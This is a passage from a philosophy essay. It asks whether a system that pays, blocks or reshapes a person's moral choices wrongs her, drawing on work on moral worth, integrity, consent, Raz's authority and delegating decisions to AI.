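Alteration is a harder case because Ana knows that she is paying and chooses to do it. If the system has made her care about what she owes her brother, she may even choose it for its own sake. She clearly fails only the third condition, because an inclination she acquired this morning is not a settled character. But an honest child who is still learning fails it too, so that condition doesn't distinguish the child from Ana. They differ in that the child's character will develop through choices like this one, whereas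 the system gave Ana her new inclination directly.

Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, asks whether people could meet Aristotle's conditions in a "moral Shangri-La", where technology makes good behaviour almost effortless. A drug helps them feel for thousands of earthquake victims at once, and when someone starts typing a gossipy email, the keyboard gives off a faint smell of apple pie. These people may not notice that they are behaving well. Frank suggests that the devices could remind them, or that it might be enough for them to know they had agreed to arrange their surroundings this way. He admits that the second suggestion needs more work before it fits Aristotle's psychology, and it doesn't apply to Ana, since she didn't agree to anything.

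### Credit for acting for the right reasons

Philosophers who write about moral worth ask whether a person deserves credit for a particular act, which is a narrower question than Aristotle's. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, distinguishes this from whether the act is desirable. If two people give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it, their gifts are equally desirable, but the donors don't deserve the same praise. On Arpaly's account, people deserve praise for doing the right thing if they do it for the reasons that make it right.

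That is different from doing it because they *believe* it is right. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that helping his friend Jim escape from slavery is a kind of theft. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds he can't, and concludes that he is a bad boy. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words, and he deserves credit because he acts on what he has seen. Huck is a problem for a rival view, described in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023), which gives credit only to people who do the right thing because it is right.

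In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) defends a view close to Arpaly's, on which an act has moral worth when the person does it for the reasons that justify it. If Ana pays because she gave her word and her brother is relying on it, she earns credit even if she never thinks about duty. In Pre-emption, though, she does nothing, so there is no act whose reasons could earn her credit.

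Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, gives more weight than most to what people would have done, arguing that someone deserves credit only if they would also have acted well in a range of similar, fairly normal circumstances. But Fearnley adds this to the usual requirement that the person actually did the right thing for the right reasons. So Ana's reliability could strengthen her claim to credit for a payment she made, but it can't earn her credit for one she didn't make. She can still be proud of being someone who would have paid.

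Consequentialists can accept most of this. Arpaly quotes Mill's remark that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action, "though much with the worth of the agent". A utilitarian can therefore say that the system produced the best result and that Ana deserves no praise for it. Markovits thinks this is harder for utilitarians, because the right-reasons account has implausible implications when combined with their theory. One likely problem case is a woman who visits a friend in hospital because he is lonely. She surely deserves credit, but on their theory her visit is right because of its effect on overall happiness, which she probably isn't thinking about.

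### Moral conformity and moral worth

In Alteration Ana does act, so it is less obvious that she earns no credit. Danaher, in a post for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, distinguishes two ways of conforming to morality. If someone holds a gun to your head and makes you give your money to a good charity, you conform in a "brute" way. If you read a book by Peter Singer, are convinced by its arguments and give the same amount, you conform by deliberating. The case against moral enhancement is that it produces brute conformity, which deserves less praise, so enhanced people's good deeds are worth less.

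John Harris holds a view of this kind. In *The Morality of Moral Neuroenhancement*, Douglas (2015) reports that Harris compares being moral to being scientific: a person can make a scientific discovery by accident, but nobody can *do science* by accident. In *Enhancing moral conformity and enhancing moral worth*, Douglas rejects three arguments, all inspired by Kant, that changing people's emotions or desires directly does less for moral worth than getting them to deliberate, even when both improve their conduct equally.

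The case of Huck Finn gives some support to Douglas. Huck deliberates and reaches the wrong answer, and he does the right thing only because he fails to act on that answer. If he deserves credit, people can act for the right reasons without having reasoned about them.

Alteration can be described in two versions. In one, the system gives Ana a bare urge to press the transfer button, and she earns no credit for giving in to it. In the other, the system makes her more responsive to her brother's position, and she pays because he is relying on her promise. On Arpaly's definition, she seems to deserve credit in the second version, because credit depends on the reasons she acts on and not on where her concern for them came from. Many people will be reluctant to give her credit because her concern came from an engineer, though most of us got ours partly from parents we didn't choose. Fearnley's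 account may explain the reluctance better. If the effect wears off by the weekend, Ana would not act well in many normal circumstances, and her motive may be too fragile to earn credit. This objection does not apply if the effect lasts for years.

If this is right, Ana could deserve credit for a payment she made only because somebody tampered with her mind, but that wouldn't make the tampering acceptable. If kidnappers leave a man among starving people and he treats those people admirably, he still has a complaint against the kidnappers.

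### Whether later approval restores anything

Suppose Ana learns about the payment in Pre-emption a week later and is sincerely glad. Her gladness can't make the payment something she chose, just as a student who looks up an answer and agrees with it hasn't solved the problem. If she is glad because her brother was owed the money, that is to her credit, but she gives up nothing by approving of a payment nobody can reverse.

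If the bank offered to take the money back, she would regain most of what she had lost, which her approval alone would not achieve. If she told the bank to leave the money with her brother because she had promised it, she would know what she was doing, choose it for its own sake and earn credit on Arpaly's view. She would be making nearly the same decision that the system took from her, though many people who would quietly fail to send money to a brother would be ashamed to take it back from him.

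### Integrity and the result machine

Bernard Williams thought utilitarians leave something out even when they give the right answer. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagines George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George strongly opposes such weapons. But if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with much more enthusiasm, so a utilitarian would tell George to take it.

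Williams objects that this treats George as "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and whatever decision is best overall. George's deepest convictions count only as one more input, which other people's projects can outweigh if enough of them conflict with it. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity. By integrity he means, roughly, that a person's actions should come from the commitments they most closely identify with.

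The objection doesn't easily apply to Ana. Williams objects to what utilitarianism requires people to do, and the system requires nothing of her. Bypassing someone can even protect their integrity. If a machine filled the post at the laboratory before George had to answer, he could keep his convictions and look for other work. The objection applies to Ana only if the payment matters to something she deeply cares about. Perhaps she let her brother down badly years ago and has been trying ever since to show him that she can be trusted. The system then takes care of the payment but makes it harder for her to show him this.

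Robert Nozick's thought experiments illustrate a similar loss. In *The Experience Machine*, he asks whether we would plug into a machine that could give us any experiences we liked. Most people say no, perhaps because they want to make a difference to the world. So Nozick adds a "result machine", which "produces in the world any result you would produce". In an example from God and the Good Life's teaching page *The Experience Machine*, the result machine produces a cure for the common cold while you enjoy the experience of discovering it. The page asks whether you would value this as much as training as a doctor and finding the cure yourself. Nozick thought the most disturbing thing about such machines was that they would live our lives for us.

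If Ana was going to pay, pre-emption is a result machine for a single act. If she wasn't, the system has produced a better result than she would have. But Nozick's machines also appeal to people who want an easier or more exciting life, and the user in the cold example is also deceived. To avoid these complications, suppose a researcher learns that a machine has found the malaria vaccine she would have found next year. She may be disappointed, and she has lost the achievement she was working towards. But if she wished the machine had not found it first, she would be wishing for a year of avoidable deaths.

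The consequentialist replies to Williams and Nozick that someone who cares about playing a part in a rescue, when others need help, is thinking about herself at the wrong moment. If two people swim towards a drowning child and the faster one gets there, the other should be relieved. Williams answered the charge of self-indulgence in a later essay by arguing that a person who refuses to do something terrible need not be thinking about his own purity. He may be thinking only of the man he would have to kill. That is a good defence of people who refuse, but it doesn't defend a swimmer who resents arriving second.

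The reply works best when the person in need doesn't care who helps, as with the drowning child. People who receive apologies, thanks or visits usually do care. Ana's brother may have wanted the money partly as a sign that his sister keeps her word, and he doesn't get that sign if he finds out that the bank sent it. In that case Ana isn't being self-indulgent if she wishes she had paid him herself, but the result was also less good for him than it looked.

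### Whether character needs practice

Aristotle compared learning to be just with learning to build or play the lyre, which people do by building and playing. If he was right, a system that makes Ana's decisions could leave her less able to make them. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2015) develops this worry from research on factory work, where automation reduced the value of skills machinists had spent years acquiring. Vallor argues that information technology could similarly cause "moral deskilling", and gives examples from automated weapons, new media and social robots. Because practical wisdom and good character require moral skills, losing them would affect more than the tasks the machines took over. Vallor also thinks technology could improve people's moral skills, but that market and cultural forces do not currently encourage this.

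Some of the best recent evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect bowel growths. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, but a fall of six percentage points within a few months is worrying.

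It supports Vallor most directly where moral skill resembles spotting an adenoma, as when someone notices that a colleague is upset or that a joke has humiliated a guest. It is less relevant to honesty. Aristotle distinguished virtues from skills. Someone who knows grammar perfectly well may still make a mistake on purpose, but an honest person doesn't cheat on purpose. If Ana keeps the money, a lack of practice at recognising promises probably won't be the reason.

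Frank argues that handing over some moral tasks could leave people better at others. A doctor whose computer reminds her to greet patients warmly may have more attention left for deciding whether a man with mild dementia is able to refuse life-saving treatment. Frank draws partly on the theory that self-control is a limited resource that runs down with use. That theory has since lost much of its support. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested it in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and found an average effect close to zero. Frank's example doesn't depend on the theory, because the doctor's time is limited even if her willpower isn't. But it does assume that she will spend the time she saves on harder decisions, and that nobody will hand those to a machine as well.

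People can also confuse practice with struggle. Fearnley describes two colleagues who each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF. Lola does it straight away, while Kirke paces for hours before overcoming his wish to keep the money. If credit depended on how strong a good motive had to be, Kirke would deserve more, which Fearnley finds hard to accept. Aristotle would agree with Fearnley, since he thought a virtuous person enjoys acting well and a merely self-controlled one has to fight temptation. Frank mentions nurses whose institution prevents them from doing what they know they ought to do for a patient. Their distress sometimes leads them to blow the whistle, but it can also leave them numb or make them consider quitting. So a technology that only weakened temptation might not deprive Ana of anything she needs, as long as she kept making the decisions.

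### From losing something to being wronged

A virtue ethicist can show that Ana loses something good in Pre-emption. But, as with the freedom to do wrong, the fact that something is valuable doesn't show that anyone owed it to her. Douglas argues similarly that if emotional enhancement fails to produce a deeper kind of moral improvement, it lacks a desirable feature, but it doesn't follow that it has an undesirable one. To show that Ana's loss wrongs her, the virtue ethicist needs a further premise, most obviously that people have a duty not to deprive one another of chances to develop or exercise good character.

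As it stands, the claim that we wrong people by depriving them of a chance to act virtuously is much too broad. If you clear the snow from an elderly neighbour's steps, the family next door lose a chance to be kind. A good vaccine gives nurses fewer chances to be brave. Nobody in these cases has done anything wrong.

The duty is more plausible for people who are responsible for someone's upbringing. If a father always apologises on his son's behalf and quietly pays for whatever the boy breaks, the son could fairly complain at twenty that his father never let him learn to face people he had hurt. But the father had this duty because he was a parent, and he breached it over many years, whereas one apology would have done no damage. Ana's bank is not responsible for her upbringing, and it has made only one payment.

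Adults might owe one another a more modest duty not to take over so much of someone's moral life that she can no longer manage it. Care-home staff who dress a resident every morning because it is quicker, until she can no longer dress herself, have wronged her even if they dressed her well. Ana could make the same complaint about a system that had settled most of her moral decisions for ten years. However, the resident is worse off than she would have been, and so is Ana if her judgement has decayed. The practice argument therefore explains the wrong by a harm, and does not identify a wrong in cases where the result is good.

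We could instead limit the duty to chances that were already the person's own. The family next door had no special claim to the snowy steps, but Ana had a claim to decide what happened to her money. This version gives the right answer in all these cases, but her claim to decide now seems to explain the wrong on its own. Suppose Ana was going to pay only to stop her brother from pestering her, and was too old and stubborn to learn anything from it. She would have exercised no virtue, earned no credit and developed no further, so the system has deprived her of none of these things, but she can still object that the bank used her money without asking her.

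Her character affects how much the wrong matters. A bank acts without her whether it moves her savings to a better account without permission or keeps her promise to her brother, but in the second case it also deprives her of the chance to do something she might have remembered with pride.

Virtue ethicists could also assess the designers' character rather than Ana's. Rosalind Hursthouse, who did much to revive virtue ethics, holds that an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. A considerate person with access to Ana's account would probably have asked her first, and designers who didn't ask may have been arrogant or officious. That would show that they acted badly. To show that they wronged Ana in particular, a virtue ethicist would have to appeal to justice, the virtue of giving people what they are due, because we can't tell from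 the designers' character whether Ana was due the decision.

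## Consent, and deference to a better judge

If the decision was Ana's to make, she could also hand it to someone else. Suppose that while her mother was still alive, she told the system to pay her brother his half of the money when it arrived, whatever she might want by then. Now it has arrived, and she wants to keep it all and tells the system not to pay him. It pays him anyway. It isn't obvious whether the system has bypassed her, since she agreed to the payment earlier but refused it when the money came.

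### Ulysses at the mast

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He told his crew to tie him to the mast, block their own ears with wax, and tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. When he begged, they followed his earlier order, and hardly anyone thinks they wronged him by doing so.

Some psychiatric advance directives work the same way. In a "Ulysses contract", a woman with bipolar disorder asks her doctors, while she is well, to admit her to hospital at the first signs of mania, even if she then insists that she has never felt better. She may know from earlier episodes that she will otherwise spend her savings and drive away her friends. Doctors who override her refusal can say they are doing what she asked.

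The usual objection is that this lets an earlier self rule a later one, since the woman who signed the contract is not the one who has to stay on the ward. Danaher replies to Hauskeller that every important choice limits what our future selves can do, but this only partly answers the objection. When people marry or take out a mortgage, somebody else gains a claim on them. Ana's promise gave her brother such a claim, but her instruction to the system didn't give anyone a claim. People can usually withdraw such instructions, as when a customer cancels a standing order.

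Being the same person doesn't give Ana's earlier opinions much authority either. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, compares two kinds of amnesia. A man who has forgotten his wife's name and discovers that he used to believe it was Lanie should probably trust that belief. If he has forgotten his moral views and discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, adopting that view because he once held it seems problematic.

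Ulysses is an easy case because he foresaw *why* he would change his mind. The song would make him want to go to the Sirens however bad an idea it was, so the crew learned nothing new from his begging. Ana's case would be similar if she knew that she becomes grasping when she is frightened about money, and had asked the system to hold her to her word for that reason. But if she has since found out that her brother spent years stealing from their mother, her refusal rests on a fact she didn't know when she gave the instruction. The words "whatever she might want" cover both situations, but she was probably thinking of only one of them.

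Legal rules often depend instead on whether the person can still make decisions. Many legal systems let patients revoke an advance directive while they still have that ability. This protects the later self, but it weakens a Ulysses contract in the early days of mania, when the contract would do the most good.

Even if the system should have stopped, Ana's earlier request weakens her complaint. She can hardly accuse the designers of deciding on their own to ignore her when she asked them to. Prior agreement can remove much of a complaint, but it doesn't make the payment something she wills today.

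### What she would have said

Usually the person has not agreed in advance, and whoever acts for them says that they *would* have. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, discusses one reason to doubt that this matters, which is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect unless someone uses it. If you are thirsty, it doesn't help that there would have been water in other circumstances.

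Imagined consent also seems to add nothing to the justification. Suppose doctors may give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because she would have consented, and she would have consented because she wants to live. Then her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion without any appeal to consent.

Enoch replies that a fact can matter even when other facts explain it. Different substances dissolve in water because of different physical structures, but for many purposes we only need to know that they dissolve. Similarly, the patient might have consented because she feared death, loved her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper, but the doctors don't need to know which. The transfusion may be permissible because she would have said yes, whatever her reason.

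The cases that best support Enoch involve people who would have refused treatment. One unconscious patient would have refused a transfusion because he is terrified of needles, and another because her Christian Science faith forbids it. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the first patient but is unsure about the second. The man may well wish he could get rid of his fear, but the woman's faith is part of who she takes herself to be, so treating her would be a kind of assault on her self.

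Enoch concludes that people value autonomy for the sake of *nonalienation*, which means living by one's own deep commitments, and *sovereignty*, which means having the final say. At dinner, Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but if he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, because it is his dinner. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty, because once he has made a decision that is his to make, it is irrelevant that he would have decided differently in other circumstances.

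### When the system enforces Ana's own values

Nonalienation and sovereignty give different answers when a system holds Ana to her own values. Suppose keeping her word matters to her more than almost anything, and she is ashamed of how much the money tempts her. She gives in and tries to move it, but the system blocks her. This satisfies the concern for nonalienation, because the desire it frustrates is one she would rather not have. But it violates her sovereignty, however well the system understands her, because it overrules her decision about her own money.

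Enoch discusses a composer who seems to have made a mistake in a score. Someone who corrects it may be respecting both her final say and her deep commitments. But if she is there insisting that it isn't a mistake, the corrector can claim to respect only her commitments. The same is true of the system that blocks Ana.

Enoch doesn't say which concern generally matters more, and thinks it varies. In sex, having the final say matters so much that no hypothetical consent could replace actual consent. Having the final say also seems to matter more in banking. Many smokers are ashamed of smoking and wish they didn't want to smoke, but we wouldn't let a bank decline their cards at the tobacconist's. If the bank may stop Ana, the reason must be her brother's claim, which would be just as good a reason if she didn't care about promises.

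The distinction also helps explain why self-binding is difficult. Ana exercised her final say when she gave the instruction last year, and that instruction is good evidence of what she cares about most deeply. She is exercising her final say again now by ordering a stop. Someone who sides with the instruction gives more weight to nonalienation, unless they think she can no longer decide, as the doctors think about the woman with mania.

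Actual consent can also fall short. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) uses the same distinction to explain why consent is extremely important yet often suspicious. If Ana's family had taught her from childhood that a daughter's property belongs to her brothers, she might readily agree to a system that gave her brother everything. She would have had the final say, but we might doubt that she was living by her own commitments.

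### Raz on authority

So far the question has been what Ana agreed to, or would have agreed to. Joseph Raz's account of authority doesn't depend on agreement. He was answering Robert Paul Wolff's anarchist argument that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, because autonomous people decide for themselves what to do, while an authority expects them to do things because it has said so. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets Wolff's argument against Raz's view.

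Raz replied that obeying can be a way of acting on one's own reasons. On his view, a directive normally binds you if you will comply better with the reasons you already have by following it than by trying to work out for yourself what they require. The directive should be based on those reasons, and it then takes their place in your deliberation. For example, if two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, they can't treat her ruling as just one more point alongside those they argued about.

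People who defer to a better judge benefit only if its ruling replaces their own judgement. Suppose Ana would get 80 out of 100 moral decisions right and the system would get 95. If she follows its advice only when she agrees with it, she does what she would have done anyway and still gets 80 right. If each decision has two options and her mistakes and the system's are unrelated, they will disagree about 23 decisions, and the system will be right in 19 of them. To benefit from its better judgement, she has to follow it when it seems wrong to her.

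Raz adds that an authority is legitimate only in matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but most people think she should choose her own, even at the risk of choosing badly.

It is less obvious which *moral* decisions belong with marriage. Forgiveness seems to, since a woman who forgives her brother because a reliable adviser told her to has hardly forgiven him. Apologies and thanks also lose much of their point if somebody else decides on them. Whether Ana owes her brother half the estate is different, because he bears the loss if she gets it wrong. It would be odd to tell him that her working it out for herself mattered more than his getting his share. The exception may still cover what she writes to him when she sends the money.

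But Raz's account is about when Ana should *obey*, and obeying requires her own judgement, since she has to recognise the authority, understand the instruction and carry it out. Even if the system had complete authority to tell her to pay, it would need further justification for paying without her. Similarly, a patient is entitled to refuse pills even when she ought to take her doctor's advice.

### Deferring to Google Morals

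Some philosophers think there is something wrong with letting anyone else settle a moral question for us. On their view, Raz's exception might cover many more decisions. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as reliably as a map gives directions. Depending on the app seems bad to many people, including Howell, even though nobody minds depending on a map.

How troubling Ana's deference is depends largely on what she asks it. Howell sees little wrong with relying on others for facts that bear on a moral question, such as what the house is worth. It is somewhat more troubling if she asks how her own values apply, for example whether her promise outweighs her children's need for a home. The most troubling question would be whether promises matter at all.

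In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) argues that the problem with deferring is that the deferrer lacks what she calls moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words, follow other people's explanations, and work out what to think about similar cases. Hills compares this to know-how, which we usually acquire by practice and can't simply learn from being told. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right, he acts rightly, but in Hills's view his act has no moral worth, because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. Markovits disagrees. She thinks moral advice can give you a good reason to act, just as a doctor's advice gives you a good reason to take a medicine.

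Howell thinks a lack of understanding only partly explains what is wrong with moral deference, and uses invented characters to show why. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he looks up the basic premises and brilliantly derives everything else. Unsophisticated Ursula can't explain her reasons or follow complicated arguments, but she reliably feels and does the right thing. Ursula seems more admirable than Urkel, even though she lacks understanding. Howell concludes that the problem with deference is that it leaves a belief isolated from the person's character. Another character, Gary, looks up every moral question. This shows that he wants to get the answers right, but whatever honesty or generosity he has "is being bypassed because of his deference".

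Hills replies that a belief acquired from someone else needn't stay disconnected from the rest of what a person thinks. Ana might learn from the app that she should pay, and only later see why and care about it. Beliefs people reach by intuition can be just as disconnected.

None of this shows that people should stop deferring. Howell thinks the flaw is in the person, not the act, and that sociopaths and young children should often defer. Hills agrees that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She describes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) makes the general point that relying on testimony may often be less than ideal, but that this doesn't show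 we would do better to disregard it.

So the dispute gives little support to a broad version of Raz's exception. If a reliable adviser says Ana should pay and she can't see why, she had better pay and try to understand the reason afterwards. Howell also denies that she gives up her autonomy by deferring, since she can freely choose to defer and freely decide whether to act on the answer, but in Pre-emption she makes neither choice.

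### Can a majority agree on behalf of everyone?

Suppose Ana's bank belongs to its customers, and 70 per cent of them vote to have the system pay everybody's moral debts. Those who voted for it chose to bind themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, but Ana voted against it and is bound by other people's choice.

Majorities often bind people who disagree with them, for instance by setting taxes and speed limits. Raz's test doesn't explain this well, because if a directive binds people because it helps them comply with their reasons, a wise dictator's directives would bind them just as well as an elected parliament's. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test therefore doesn't capture what makes democratic authority legitimate, and Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz can't convincingly explain where such authority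 comes from.

Hypothetical consent does no better. Enoch says that a dictatorship whose rule fitted everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship if they had no say. In a real disagreement, it would be absurd to force a policy on someone and tell them that they would have accepted it under the right conditions. A vote gives Ana a share in the final say, which neither wise rule nor hypothetical consent can give her. But having a share in a decision is less than consenting to it, and most people think that even a fair majority vote can't authorise some things, such as taking one of her kidneys.

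A vote for Blocking looks fairly similar to ordinary law. Ana can't move the money, but she can complain, campaign and try to win the next vote, and she may be able to change banks. Alteration is harder to justify by a vote. People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result partly because they remain free to argue against it, and a system that adjusts their moral views may weaken their wish to do so. The God Machine's assembly had the same problem, because the machine could change the minds of the people reviewing it.

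### Compulsory and voluntary enhancement

The debate on moral enhancement raises the same question on a much larger scale. Persson and Savulescu want to prevent what they call Ultimate Harm, which would make worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. They argue that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do as much good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many lives. That is why they worry so much about a few malevolent people with powerful weapons, and why they wanted enhancement to be compulsory.

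Vojin Rakić agrees that moral enhancement is important, because people who know what is right often fail to do it. But he thinks it should be voluntary, and accuses Persson and Savulescu of a bias towards survival at any cost. If people freely choose to become better, he argues, enhancement won't curtail their freedom. That doesn't follow as it stands, since a man could freely choose to become a slave. The argument is more convincing if people can stop the treatment when they like.

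But the most dangerous people are as unlikely to volunteer for enhancement as for the God Machine. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, would destroy the world if they could. Even if 99 per cent of them volunteered, 80 would be left, and one might be enough to do it. But a compulsory programme that failed to reach or to change 1 per cent of them would also leave 80. The argument therefore supports compulsion only if compulsion would reach nearly everyone and the treatment would nearly always work.

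Persson and Savulescu also argue that enhancement wouldn't reduce anyone's freedom. If freedom is compatible with our actions being fully determined, enhancement only means that we are more often determined to do what we think is good. If freedom requires that our actions are not fully determined, we keep that freedom, and it limits how effective enhancement can be. This argument is about whether an enhanced person acts freely, not about who may decide to enhance her, which is the point of Rakić's insistence on choice.

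### Enhancing people in secret

Parker Crutchfield takes the case for compulsion further in *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2019), arguing that *if* moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it is a matter of public health, and that by the standards of public health ethics it would be better to enhance people without their knowledge. As the bioethics news site BioEdge explains, some people would refuse to take part in an open programme, and the government would have to compel them by excluding them from parts of social life, fining them or imprisoning them. A secret programme would not need these penalties. Crutchfield also thinks it would treat people more equally, but accepts that it would be less transparent.

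The argument is conditional, so a reader who finds the conclusion appalling can treat it as a reason to reject compulsion. In *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy* (2019), Zambrano objects that a secret programme would not meet the conditions for public health measures that restrict liberty, and would undermine people's autonomy more than an open one. Crutchfield rejects both objections in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019).

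Crutchfield is right that threats and prisons restrict liberty, but the secret programme avoids them only by making sure that nobody knows there is anything to refuse. Most of us would rather meet a pickpocket than a mugger, because a pickpocket uses less force, but we haven't given either of them permission to take our money. Similarly, the secret programme lacks people's consent even if they would prefer it to open force.

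A more basic objection is that people can't consent to or contest a policy they don't know about. At best, its defenders could say that people would have agreed. On Enoch's account, that might answer a worry about nonalienation but never one about sovereignty. Raz's theory doesn't help them either. In his later work, he held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since they can't improve their conduct by following directives they have never heard of.

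Secrecy doesn't always rule out consent, though. Patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and voters can approve of unmarked police cars without knowing where the cars are. A town could vote to let its water company add a moral enhancer on unannounced dates. This would be less secret than the programme Crutchfield defends, and the residents would at least have had a say. They could also vote to stop it the following year, although the enhancer might have changed their views about enhancers by then.

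## Handing moral decisions to AI systems

People who let a machine make a moral decision usually do so willingly. For example, a manager might ask a program which of two employees to dismiss, or a judge might pass the sentence a program recommends. Nobody has bypassed the manager or the judge, since either could have decided and chose not to. But the employees and the defendant, whom the decision is about, didn't choose to let a program make it.

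An AI's decision might therefore wrong the person who would otherwise have made it, or the person it is about. It might also be a loss without wronging anyone in particular, as when a language dies out and everyone loses a little. The discussion so far has focused on Ana, who would have made the decision. Philosophers who object to AI decisions often do so on behalf of people in her brother's position, whom the decision is about.

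### An executive lets an AI choose whom to fire

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Semler (2025) imagines an executive, Camilla, who has to dismiss one of two employees because of budget cuts. The choice is hard, but there is a right answer. Company policy lets her delegate the decision, and she considers a coin toss, her assistant manager and an AI system. The coin is too unreliable to use. To test whether anything besides unreliability would be wrong with using the AI, Semler supposes that it is as reliable as the assistant. Either would pick the person Camilla would have picked and give her good reasons for the choice.

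Semler nevertheless thinks Camilla does something wrong if she asks the AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a moral agent, who can form intentions and act for moral reasons, can perform a moral action. Everything else merely behaves, as the wind does.
2. Existing AI systems are not moral agents.
3. So if Camilla lets the AI choose, mere behaviour takes the place of a moral action.
4. A decision to dismiss someone ought to be a moral action, for the sake of both the person dismissed and the person whose job it was to decide.
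5. So Camilla should not let the AI choose.

Some people doubt the second premise. Semler quotes Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's remark that a bullet that chose its own targets would be a very different sort of bullet. Semler replies that a hurricane does far more than a gust of wind and still isn't an agent. Imitating an agent isn't enough either, since an actor who plays a murderer hasn't killed anybody. *Against Moral Deference* (2026) similarly classes a car that calculates the least harmful way to crash as a kind of ethical agent, but a morally passive one. Some of Semler's evidence about AI is out of date, such as language models' trouble with multiplying long numbers. But the argument about Camilla already assumes that the system gets the right answer, so better systems don't refute it unless they also have intentions and act for moral reasons.

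The fourth premise is harder to defend. Suppose the AI picks Fabiana, who thinks it should have picked her colleague. Semler says that an AI can harm her but can't wrong her, because it has no duties to breach. A man can demand an apology or compensation from an angry passer-by who knocks him over, but not from the wind. If the assistant had chosen Fabiana, she could have asked whether he had treated her unjustly, but in Semler's view she has no complaint to make when the AI chooses her.

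Fabiana might say that she would rather be harmed than both harmed and wronged. Semler replies that someone who never makes promises never breaks one, but the people around him miss out on something valuable. In the same way, an AI can neither violate nor respect Fabiana's right to a fair decision, so the right is no longer any use to her. It would be different if the firm went bankrupt and everyone lost their jobs, because then nobody would have failed to respect her rights.

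A stronger objection is that *Camilla* wrongs Fabiana. Semler accepts that Fabiana can blame Camilla for using the AI, but thinks this misplaces the wrong, because Fabiana's grievance is that she lost her job, not that an algorithm was involved. This reply is hard to accept. If a judge sent a man to prison on the toss of a coin, the man could complain that the judge imprisoned him, as well as that the judge tossed a coin to decide. Camilla likewise dismisses Fabiana, and the AI only told her whom to dismiss. If people can wrong one another through machines, Fabiana still has the complaint that Semler thinks she has lost. She can say that Camilla settled her future without thinking about her, which is a serious complaint even if the AI picked the right person.

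Semler also thinks that people who hand over their moral decisions lose something themselves. In a case called Moral Shrinking, AI systems become so reliable that people give them every moral decision, and hardly anybody performs a moral action except to set up the machines. Semler thinks this world would be worse than ours even if people took full responsibility for what the machines did, because moral action is valuable in itself. Similarly, a person who avoids relationships avoids heartbreak but misses an important part of life. People in such a world would also get out of practice at making moral decisions and grow more distant from one another.

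Semler's final conclusion is more modest, objecting mainly to handing over decisions that are difficult or have high stakes for somebody. Semler sees nothing wrong with an AI calendar that decides whose meeting comes first. Fabiana can also waive her claim, perhaps because she trusts the AI more than she trusts Camilla, but Camilla can't waive it for her.

Even an AI that *was* a moral agent might be the wrong one to decide. In a later chapter, Semler imagines a system that understands moral reasons and acts on them but feels nothing. It would be fine for such a system to run a garage and decide whether to move a customer up the queue because her cat is ill. People would be more troubled if it had to decide whether to send a soldier under its command on a mission that might kill her, because a commander's relationship with a soldier seems to call for more than sound moral reasoning.

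### Bearing the weight of a decision

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) is about decisions that change somebody's life and fall to people who already have duties to that person, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. Susienka argues that when life or liberty is at stake, respect for the person's dignity requires a human being to make the decision their own, knowing what it will mean for that person. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and argues that the person deserves it even when the decision is correct and every expert would agree with it, so having somebody to blame for mistakes is not enough.

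The argument borrows from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguished two kinds of respect in 1977. Appraisal respect is esteem that people earn, for example by being honest or playing the piano well. Recognition respect is what we owe to everyone because they are persons, and we show it by taking that fact seriously when we decide how to treat them. A judge may have lost esteem for a burglar but still owes him recognition. Susienka adds that recognition requires somebody to see the defendant as a moral equal and to face what the sentence will do to him. On this view, an AI that sentenced everyone by the same rules would treat them all alike but recognise none of them, because it isn't conscious of itself, has no emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability. A person who merely read out the AI's verdict wouldn't provide that recognition either.

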